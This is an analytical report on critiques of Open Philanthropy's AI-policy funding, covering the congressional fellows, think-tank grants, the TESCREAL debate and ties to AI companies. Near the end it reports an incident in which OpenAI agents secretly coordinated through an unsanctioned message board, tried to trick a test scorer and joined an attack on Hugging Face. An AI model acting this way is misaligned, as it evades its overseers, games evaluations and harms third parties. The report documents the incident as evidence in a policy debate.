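# AI ethics critiques of Open Philanthropy's influence on AI policy

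## What is Open Philanthropy, and what has it paid for in AI policy?

Open Philanthropy is an American organization that directs money from wealthy donors to causes it selects through research, including global health, farm animal welfare and the risks of advanced AI. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It began making grants on AI safety in 2015, and some of that money has gone to people and institutions that advise the US government on AI.

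Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) covered those policy grants and described more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on existential dangers would steer lawmakers away from the faults of systems already in use. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus "speculative science fiction." Both also worried that the resulting rules would favor leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which had ties to Open Philanthropy.

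In this dispute, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Present harms are harms from AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance, exploited labor and disinformation. Researchers who work mainly on present harms usually call their field AI ethics. AI safety researchers study how increasingly capable systems might fail or how people might misuse them. The two communities overlap, and the labels are loose. Open Philanthropy made its AI grants under a program named Potential Risks from Advanced AI, so most of them count as AI safety grants.

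### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

The organization grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), GiveWell formed a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz started in 2011. The partnership was first called GiveWell Labs. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, dates the organization from 2011. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, counts from the launch of the Open Philanthropy name, and in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) he called 2024 its tenth anniversary.

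Open Philanthropy's staff usually investigate and recommend a grant, and Good Ventures pays for it, so both publish pages about the same grants. Other donors have recently provided a larger share of the money. In 2025 the organization directed over $1 billion, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives this growing mix of donors as the reason it changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

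Open Philanthropy is closely connected with effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find how to do the most good with given resources. Smith writes that the organization's founders and many early employees were sympathetic to EA. Berger told him that the label now carries "a lot of baggage" and that much of the staff comes from outside the movement, but that the organization still funds a lot of EA's infrastructure.

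### Why AI

Berger summarized the original case for AI as "a low probability, but a really big outcome." The case rests on expected value, which is the amount at stake multiplied by the chance of making a difference. For illustration, if a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, and a set of grants lowered its probability by one in a million, the grants would almost certainly change nothing, but on average they would save 8,000 lives. Longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, raises the stakes much further because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing.

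That calculation depends entirely on the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody can measure. Venkatasubramanian raised this point with Politico, asking what such claims were based on and how likely they were to come true. Berger, who spent most of his career at Open Philanthropy on global health, writes that he also doubted at first that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues there thought. He has since moved toward their view because AI has progressed faster than he expected.

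The other part of the case was neglectedness, or how little money and work a problem already receives. If few funders have entered a field, its best opportunities are probably still open, and an extra dollar does more there than in a crowded field. In 2015 very few philanthropists took the risks of rapid AI progress seriously, so Open Philanthropy paid for training programs and young research centers, in a spirit Berger's letter calls highly speculative. The same test counts against causes with established support. When Smith asked why the organization did not spend more on protecting American democracy, Berger answered that the cause was less neglected. By the same logic, a present harm that already has advocates and funders will rank below an equally serious problem that has neither.

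### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

The fellowship that Politico described began as an Open Philanthropy program, advertised on an effective altruist forum in 2021. *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* presented it as a way to expand the community working in areas where US policy and the funder's longtermist projects overlapped, especially AI and biosecurity. Applicants needed an aptitude for policy work, some background in technology, and "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities."

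In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first cohort, which Politico reported as "nearly $3 million". Open Philanthropy lists the host organizations of the 15 fellows. Ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, including the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Five went into government. One joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office, and another joined a Senate Commerce subcommittee. The other three went to the Defense Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and the federal cybersecurity agency.

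Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the notice for the following year's round, describes how the program worked. Fellows seeking placements at agencies and think tanks trained part-time for about ten weeks, while those seeking placements in Congress trained full-time in Washington for three weeks. They then looked for a host, with coaching and introductions to hiring managers, and left the program if no office accepted them. Placements could last up to two years. The standard stipend was $105,000, or $70,000 for junior fellows at think tanks, plus $15,000 a year toward health care. Duties in Congress included briefing members, preparing for hearings and drafting legislation.

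This gave an office a full-time specialist at no cost to its own budget. According to Politico, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows on Capitol Hill and in federal agencies. The model was not new, and TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund technology fellows in Congress. Both supporters and critics told Politico that such programs help make up for Washington's shortage of technically trained staff.

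Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who ran the fellowship from the start, turned it into a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, in 2022. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that Open Philanthropy had housed the project because he had never run a nonprofit and at first had no legal entity. He said it then gave the new institute launch grants. Open Philanthropy would not tell Politico how much it had spent on the fellows since the first grant. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists a $100,000 gift from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund in 2022. Horizon's largest gifts in 2024 came through National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, which pass on money from donors the filings do not name.

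By October 2023, Horizon fellows worked for all three senators whom Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on for AI legislation: Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Young's fellow worked mainly on biosecurity. Another fellow worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring companies to get a government license to develop advanced AI. Politico also found current or former fellows at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

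Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. The early notices are in tension with the first statement. Besides the 2021 wording on alignment, Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy mentioned candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also promised "ideological diversity." Horizon's web page later omitted that language. So in the first two rounds, an interest in the funder's subject was an advantage. The fellows' work was more varied. Zwetsloot's examples include auditing AI tools for equity and helping to run a federal program of free COVID tests.

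### Grants to think tanks and advocates

The largest policy grants went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records $55 million over five years, awarded by Open Philanthropy in January 2019 to launch the center. Open Philanthropy expected governments to make consequential decisions about AI and wanted officials to have good advice. It also thought that national security circles cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races.

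Open Philanthropy feared that AI regulation might be premature and harmful, and that CSET could prompt it by drawing attention to AI. It also said it would need to reconsider its support if CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, left. Matheny left for the Biden White House and later became president of the RAND Corporation, and by 2023 he was recommending AI licensing to Congress. Open Philanthropy continued to fund CSET under his successor.

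Sources differ on how much Open Philanthropy added to CSET's funding in 2021. Politico reported $42 million, the figure CSET had announced. Open Philanthropy lists two grants that year, $8 million in January and $38.92 million over three years in August, which total $46.92 million. Open Philanthropy's figures are the better guide because the three grants it lists from 2019 to 2021 total $101.9 million, which fits CSET's statement that its funding had passed $100 million. Adding $42 million to the $55 million from 2019 gives only $97 million.

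Open Philanthropy was funding RAND, a large research institute that advises the US government, before its grants there involved AI. *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* describes a $103,000 grant from 2014 for a study of marijuana legalization. The grants grew under Matheny. In April 2023, RAND received $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he chose to fund a technology policy training program and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Politico described the gift as money to research "potential risks from advanced AI," but that phrase is the name of Open Philanthropy's program.

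RAND received another $10.5 million in October 2023, under the title *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Good Ventures lists two later gifts of $2.5 million each, *Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, and Matheny assigned a further $6 million to RAND's *Technology and Security Policy Center*. In September 2025, RAND received $10 million over three years to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, which reproduces the funder's grant notes. These six gifts total $37 million, excluding a $10 million grant for biosecurity research that, according to Politico, RAND received in May 2023.

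The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank, received less. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects* lists a 2020 grant of $116,744 for work by Paul Scharre, who later advocated licensing. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* lists $5.1 million over three years from July 2022, and Good Ventures reports a renewal of $8.3 million in June 2025.

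The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organized the May 2023 open letter warning of a "risk of extinction from AI." Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a $5.16 million grant to the group six months before the letter, and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* records another $4 million in April 2023. Open Philanthropy ended its support that October, five months after the letter, with a $1.9 million "exit grant," enough for about a year of operations, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*. Newer recipients include the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, with $11.5 million over two years in Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*, and the Center for Responsible Innovation, to which Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million for work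 that includes promoting AI issues.

Luke Muehlhauser, who led the AI governance team and investigated the first CSET grant, wrote in late 2024 that his team spent almost no time advocating specific policies and instead paid many people and organizations to develop and debate them. He was unsure how large the risk was, which dangers were worst and how soon they might arrive, so most of the money went to training people and to basic research. Grantees often disagreed, and some doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk. Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-center advocacy, and his team recommended such projects to other donors. Muehlhauser favored substantial regulation of the leading AI companies.

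The grants listed above support his description of the mix, since most of the money went to fellowships, training programs and think tank research. But the critics object mainly to which people and institutions the funder chooses, and by his account the funder and its donors still make that choice.

### The scale in 2026

For years AI was a minor part of the organization's giving. As of 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* put the program's total at more than $450 million across about 320 grants. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and expects them to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts the next-largest funder in the field,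 Longview Philanthropy, at $60 million for 2025.

Coefficient Giving describes the money as going to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding," which means recruiting and training people and starting organizations, so these sums are not policy budgets. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new group for research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend).

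Coefficient Giving is also expanding its policy work. In July 2026, its *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* announced the first person to hold that post. Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that the funder had supported from early on. He oversees US AI policy and government relations, while Muehlhauser's team has turned mainly to international work. According to the funder's 2026 job notice, *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, the new team aims to build institutions and "durable cross-partisan coalitions" for governing AI. The funder expects new grantmakers to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, and sometimes substantially more.

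Coefficient Giving has not published a separate total for AI policy. The grants above to CSET, RAND, CNAS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Center for Responsible Innovation and the first class of fellows add up to about $170 million since 2019. That is a rough minimum, because it omits Horizon's later funding and many smaller recipients but includes some money that CSET and RAND used to study technologies other than AI.

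## What do Gebru and Torres argue, and how well does the argument hold?

The critics in Politico objected to the fellows and to the rules they might help write. Timnit Gebru had already made a broader charge in a November 2022 Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*. Gebru is a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Her essay appeared weeks after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's best-known donors.

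Gebru and Torres argue that rich donors in and around effective altruism (EA) pay for research the donors call AI safety. In their account, researchers follow the funding, so the donors' priorities become the field's. The stated aim is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, should benefit humanity. Organizations that adopt this aim, they say, end up racing to build ever larger models, and marginalized people bear the harm those models cause.

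Open Philanthropy's grants confirm that donors pay for AI safety, and the funder would probably not deny steering researchers, since that is what "fieldbuilding" means. The claim that this money fuels a race to build AGI is harder to support. Donors who fear AGI seem to have good reason to slow it down, so the argument needs an explanation of why their money would speed it up. Gebru and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, offered one in 2024.

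### The TESCREAL bundle

Their paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*, appeared in the journal First Monday that April. In it, they ask why anyone wants to build AGI and answer that the motive comes from a cluster of seven ideologies, whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) describes their sources as writings by the movement's leaders, investigative reporting on money and connections, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. The descriptions below follow Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a website based on the paper.

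| Ideology | Central belief | People and events in the paper's account |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to redesign their bodies and minds | Julian Huxley promoted the word in 1957 |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit | Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon outrun human understanding | Ray Kurzweil predicts this for 2045 |
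| Cosmism | Posthuman minds should spread through the universe and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel wrote a manifesto in 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the blog LessWrong in 2009 |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation show how to do the most good | William MacAskill and Toby Ord helped start an Oxford center in 2011 |
| Longtermism | Protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority | Nick Bostrom estimated how many people the future could hold |

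Gebru and Torres group the seven ideologies together because they share ancestry and members, and because the same rich backers, including Dustin Moskovitz, have given them influence. They also find that the seven share a preoccupation with IQ and a story about humanity's fate in which AGI brings either paradise or extinction. This story supplies the motive missing from Gebru's essay. If a well-designed AGI would create a paradise and a badly designed one would kill everybody, then people who consider themselves careful have a reason to build it before anyone else does.

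Gebru and Torres trace transhumanism back to Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the improvement of human "stock." His followers encouraged people they considered fit to have children and tried to stop others from doing so. California, for example, forcibly sterilized people from 1909 until 1979. Julian Huxley, who promoted transhumanism in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres regard modern transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics, in which individuals choose their own enhancements and technologies such as genetic engineering replace control over breeding.

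Gebru and Torres then argue that a company can use the word "safety" to its advantage, warning of an AGI catastrophe to present itself as humanity's protector while "simultaneously creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability" (quoted in Jaiswal). In their account, such warnings also lead regulators and reporters to ask about a future machine instead of the Kenyan workers whom OpenAI's contractor paid as little as $1.32 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. The paper quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter."

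Gebru and Torres propose building systems for defined tasks instead. An engineer who builds a tool to detect a crop disease can specify which crops and conditions it must handle and then measure its errors, but nobody can write such a specification for a system meant to perform any task. Gebru and Torres cite Galactica, a model that Meta advertised as able to summarize papers, solve math problems "and more." Meta withdrew the public demo after three days.

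This engineering argument is the strongest part of the paper, and it does not depend on the claims about Galton and eugenics. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also opposes AGI as the field's organizing goal, on the ground that people who invoke it disagree about what it is and what it is for. The engineering argument is limited because testers can still check a general system for particular uses and dangers, and Open Philanthropy paid RAND to do some of that. But they cannot certify it for unforeseen uses, so the assurance will always be incomplete.

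### What the paper claims about Open Philanthropy

Gebru and Torres discuss Open Philanthropy only briefly in the paper. Globaia, which gives section numbers for its claims, reports that they list it among EA organizations and mention its 2017 grant to OpenAI and the $5.16 million it gave to the Center for AI Safety, whose executive director also advises xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

Globaia's chart names xAI as the recipient of Open Philanthropy's November 2022 grant to the Center for AI Safety, but xAI received none of the money, and Musk did not found the company until 2023. The grant therefore proves less than the chart suggests. An xAI adviser does also work at the Center, which shows that people who warn of catastrophe and people who build AI belong to overlapping circles. That is much of what Gebru and Torres want to establish.

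Torres came closer to discussing Open Philanthropy's AI policy work a year earlier, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023). Torres called Luke Muehlhauser "a TESCREAList" and quoted his line that "the world must be saved by mathematicians, computer scientists, and philosophers." Torres identified Muehlhauser as a former colleague of Yudkowsky's but didn't mention that he led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance.

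Neither grant paid for fellows in Congress or for research at a Washington think tank. Anyone who uses the paper to criticize that spending has to show that the people who award or receive the money hold the bundle's beliefs, and that those beliefs affect the advice officials get. The call for alignment with the funder's longtermist priorities in the 2021 fellowship notice is some evidence of selection for longtermism, one of the seven ideologies, but not for cosmism.

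### Did effective altruist money start the race?

The dates don't fit the simplest version of Gebru's claim well. Demis Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010, with early money from Musk, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. EA's Oxford center followed in 2011 and at first worked mainly on global poverty. In 2015 Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, two years before Open Philanthropy's grant.

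Gebru's list of donors in Wired includes Musk and Thiel, so her argument depends on whether they count as effective altruists. Musk called MacAskill's longtermist book "a close match for my philosophy," but only in 2022, seven years after he helped start OpenAI. Thiel is connected to an older part of the TESCREAL bundle through Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. He gave it more than $1.6 million, and Hassabis sought his investment after its 2010 summit. The bundle therefore explains the early money better than EA does, which may be why the 2024 paper covers seven ideologies while the Wired essay mostly covered one.

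Anthropic is a better case for the critics. According to the paper's figures, as given by Globaia, the company raised $704 million within a year of its founding in 2021, and $500 million of that, about 70%, came from Bankman-Fried's companies. EA-aligned investors, including Moskovitz, therefore helped create one of today's leading competitors, although the race had already been under way for years.

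Businesses provided much larger sums. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI grew to a reported $10 billion in 2023. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) describes donors who helped build AI as a nonprofit research field and then struggled to stay relevant as costs rose and corporations took over.

Torres acknowledged in 2023 that Microsoft and Google were "of course driven by the profit motive" and argued that the ideology was an equally necessary part of the explanation. The summary of Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, makes the stronger claim that the race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia." The earlier claim is easier to defend. People who expected a Singularity named the goal and found its first investors, and commercial competition then greatly expanded the effort. Founders' biographies cannot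 establish whether Google or Microsoft would have pursued general-purpose AI without those pioneers.

### Do the seven ideologies belong together?

Despite its title, Ozy Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, in Asterisk magazine, concedes part of Torres's argument. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite halt to AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen considers delay deadly, but Brennan argues that both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

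Brennan objects to treating shared premises as a shared creed. An effective altruist can find the arguments about AI risk convincing without any interest in becoming posthuman. Going by his public account, Berger fits this description, since he came from global health and was at first skeptical of the focus on AI.

Torres's definitions make the problem worse. In the Truthdig essay, Torres first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses "most or all" of the bundle, and later as "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies." Since longtermism grew out of EA, the looser definition covers nearly every longtermist in the movement, along with people who merely have ties to both. A critic can then take evidence about committed transhumanists and apply it to an EA donor who has never thought about mind uploading.

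James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt, criticize the TESCREAL argument from the left in their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They returned to these themes in a 2025 episode of the podcast Bungacast, *Are we living in fast times?*, whose agenda included what is wrong with the acronym and what futurism might replace the "bourgeois" kind. Their left-wing defense of transhumanism is a small counterexample to the picture of TESCREAL as a bundle of libertarians and billionaires.

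"Conspiracy" is too strong a word for the whole argument, though. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were active Extropians in the 1990s, and both went on to shape later parts of the bundle. Torres had also described the range from "doomers" to "accelerationists" before Brennan wrote, and compared the ideologies to towns that have sprawled into one another until nobody can find the borders. That comparison suits the history well, but it does not show that people at opposite ends of the range share the same opinions.

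*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critical study of AGI discourse, names Gebru and Torres among skeptics who risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. This matters for AI policy because Yudkowsky would stop AI research, while Andreessen would free it from regulation. A senator who knew that a Senate fellow was a "TESCREAList" still wouldn't know whether to expect advice for or against restricting AI.

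### Does a eugenic origin discredit a policy?

An idea's origins do not by themselves show that it is wrong, and philosophers call rejecting a claim on that basis the genetic fallacy. Whether a rule that developers must test models for help with biological weapons prevents attacks does not depend on what Huxley believed in 1957. The same kind of argument can be made against the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces their talk of secular religion to theological arguments of the early and mid-20th century, which does not show whether they are right either.

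Origins matter if the old assumption still has influence, and Gebru and Torres offer evidence of this beyond a shared history. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes "dysgenic pressures," the fear that less intelligent people will have more children than others. In the 1990s, he also sent an email to the Extropian mailing list claiming that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to Torres, he later apologized for a slur in the email but did not withdraw the claim. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a system for scoring people that deducted points for an IQ below 120 and gave low value to work on poverty or climate change. If an organization used such a system to select people, that would be a direct reason to distrust its judgment. But the Centre's test is not evidence about Open Philanthropy's fellowship, whose published criteria did not mention IQ.

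In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) extend the argument about AI safety's eugenic origins to current research. Drawing on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, they contend that the modern idea of the human took white, wealthy men as its model, and that AI safety inherited this idea and its eugenic roots. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it central.

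Part of that result comes from how the papers were sorted. Silva and Oduro assigned each paper to a single class by its title and abstract. They defined AI ethics to include research on discrimination, and safety to cover misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk, so a paper mainly about racial bias would normally count as ethics. The figures do show a sharp division of labor in the field, and the near absence of race even as a secondary subject is striking. But they cannot show that eugenics caused the division, because a field that began with worry about losing control of machines and had no historical link to eugenics might be divided in much the same way.

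*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) offers a better way to use the history. It separates the general concept of AI safety, that AI should not cause serious harm, from particular conceptions of it, which specify whose harm counts and what future is worth protecting. Most people can accept the general concept, but eugenic assumptions could enter through a particular conception. A critic taking this approach would look for those assumptions in a grant's selection criteria or a bill's definition of harm, and then argue for better criteria or a better definition.

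### Is the risk hypothetical?

The critics first object that AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter defines it by economically valuable work, while other founders of the field have defined it by human cognitive abilities or by learning in any environment. People cannot estimate the danger of something they have not specified, and past forecasts give little reason for confidence, since Yudkowsky once predicted the Singularity for 2025. In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also argues that talk of AGI makes its arrival seem inevitable and gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" about the AI that people already live with.

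Longtermist calculations add to the suspicion. Bostrom estimated that the future could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people. If so, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would add 10¹⁸ expected lives, more than a hundred million times the number of people alive today. No evidence could establish or refute a reduction that small, yet by this reasoning it would outweigh any present need.

Brennan replies that hardly anyone works on AI for this reason. He says those who work on it generally expect advanced AI before 2100 and think the danger is substantial, and that many philosophers in these movements treat arguments from minuscule probabilities as paradoxes to escape. The TESCREAL paper's own survey of opinion supports Brennan, since some leading figures it cites put the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 16 to 20% or more. At those odds, the risk to the eight billion people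 alive today is reason enough to worry, and the dispute becomes factual. The "low probability" in Berger's original case falls somewhere between those odds and a minuscule chance.

Brennan's essay mainly targets Torres's solo articles and is less persuasive against the joint paper. Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation, and Brennan reasonably asks what would happen to premature babies who depend on it. Gebru and Torres together make a much milder demand, for systems that engineers can specify and test. Brennan also answers the charge of neglecting the living by pointing out that Open Philanthropy's "portfolio" includes global health as well as AI safety. That is a good answer about malaria, but it doesn't address the harm to someone denied a job by a faulty algorithm.

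Berger thinks events have begun to settle the factual dispute. In 2026 he told Smith that the early AI bets "look quite prescient" and that the world was now seeing "exactly the stuff" his colleagues had predicted. Smith's example was that July's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the evaluator METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board when they were supposed to be working in isolation, and tried to trick the scorer of a hacking test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language summary of METR's report.

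Redwood has a conflict of interest. Coefficient Giving awarded it $36.6 million in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, so a grantee helped produce evidence that makes its funder look farsighted. But two of the three investigators came from METR, and OpenAI described related incidents at the Black Hat security conference, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), so there is no good reason to doubt that the attack happened.

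It refutes one version of the skeptical case. Safety researchers had long warned that capable systems might pursue a goal by means their makers had not approved, and might cooperate to do it. Large numbers of agents have now done so, harming a real company. Suresh Venkatasubramanian's 2023 phrase "speculative science fiction" no longer describes that part of the worry.

These findings fall far short of showing that AI could cause human extinction. The agents were trying to beat a test, and nothing in the findings shows that they were trying to harm anyone, could have survived a determined effort to shut them down, or could have done irreparable damage. Optimists may see the episode as a warning that came early enough to be useful, and pessimists as a small preview of a catastrophe. It also doesn't show that Open Philanthropy's grants have made a catastrophe less likely, since a funder can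 foresee a danger and still spend badly on it.

Gebru and Torres could also cite the break-in as evidence for their argument. OpenAI gave general-purpose agents an open-ended task, and the agents attacked the test itself, which is close to what Gebru and Torres mean by a system that nobody can adequately test. The break-in was also a present harm, and an identifiable company was responsible for it.

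## Does the money give one funder, or the AI companies, a hold on policy?

In Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, two ethics specialists alleged that the Horizon fellowship gave people with a conflict of interest access to lawmakers. Fellows could have such a conflict even if their worries about AI were well founded.

### Fellows who work on their funder's subject

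Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, or draft bills or brief members on subjects where their backers might gain. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected more to the lack of openness. He thought that Open Philanthropy, by paying the fellows through Horizon, seemed to be masking their ties to it, to effective altruism and to AI companies. He compared the arrangement to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using a seemingly independent foundation to put foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

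Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the program was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals." He also denied that Horizon screened for beliefs or chose fellows' offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said that the funder had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were consultants to Open Philanthropy. But the funder's 2022 call for candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks may have affected who applied. People who choose to study catastrophes probably take them more seriously than most, though their interest doesn't commit them to a particular opinion.

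Zwetsloot did not tell Politico how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original grant. Horizon had become a separate organization, but it still relied heavily on money from Moskovitz and Tuna.

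There is little evidence that fellows steered their offices. Senator Richard Blumenthal's fellow came straight from OpenAI, and the senator's office would not say whether the fellow was working on Blumenthal's plan to license AI companies. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said that senior aides supervised its fellow. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked mostly on semiconductor and research legislation, and the committee later hired the fellow. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill to give American customers priority for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped. The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A source close to Horizon said that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments and heavy regulation.

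Stretton's rule does not require proof of steering, since conflict-of-interest rules exist to remove the temptation. But applying it strictly would end most specialist fellowships, because donors seldom pay for expertise in subjects they don't care about. Skaggs's remedy, full disclosure, is easier to defend because it takes little effort and lets a senator decide how much to discount the advice.

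The funder may have a stronger hold on researchers than on Congress. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a later Politico feature, several AI and biosecurity researchers would criticize the EA network only anonymously because they feared losing funding. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers, said on the record that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed researchers to present issues as catastrophic to win Open Philanthropy grants. The center replied that its work on large biological threats "long predated" its first grant in 2016, and that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to study existential risks. The researchers' fear does not show that the funder would have withdrawn a grant, but in a small field with one dominant donor, such fear can keep people quiet even if the donor never asks them to be.

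### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. A year earlier, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. In 2023, OpenAI and Asana still shared a board member, Adam D'Angelo.

The ties to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz invested in its $124 million funding round in 2021. As of 2023, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been roommates with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had just joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that helps oversee the company.

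Levine told Politico that the grant to OpenAI paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Levine called it "misguided" to think that the organization, its donors or its grantees acted for money. Moskovitz said that he had invested in Anthropic to promote safety and that any returns would go to his philanthropy.

These are good answers to a charge of greed, but greed is only part of the problem. A director has duties to a company even without owning shares in it. Friends, relatives and former colleagues of a company's leaders may also trust it more than outsiders would, and so favor looser rules for it.

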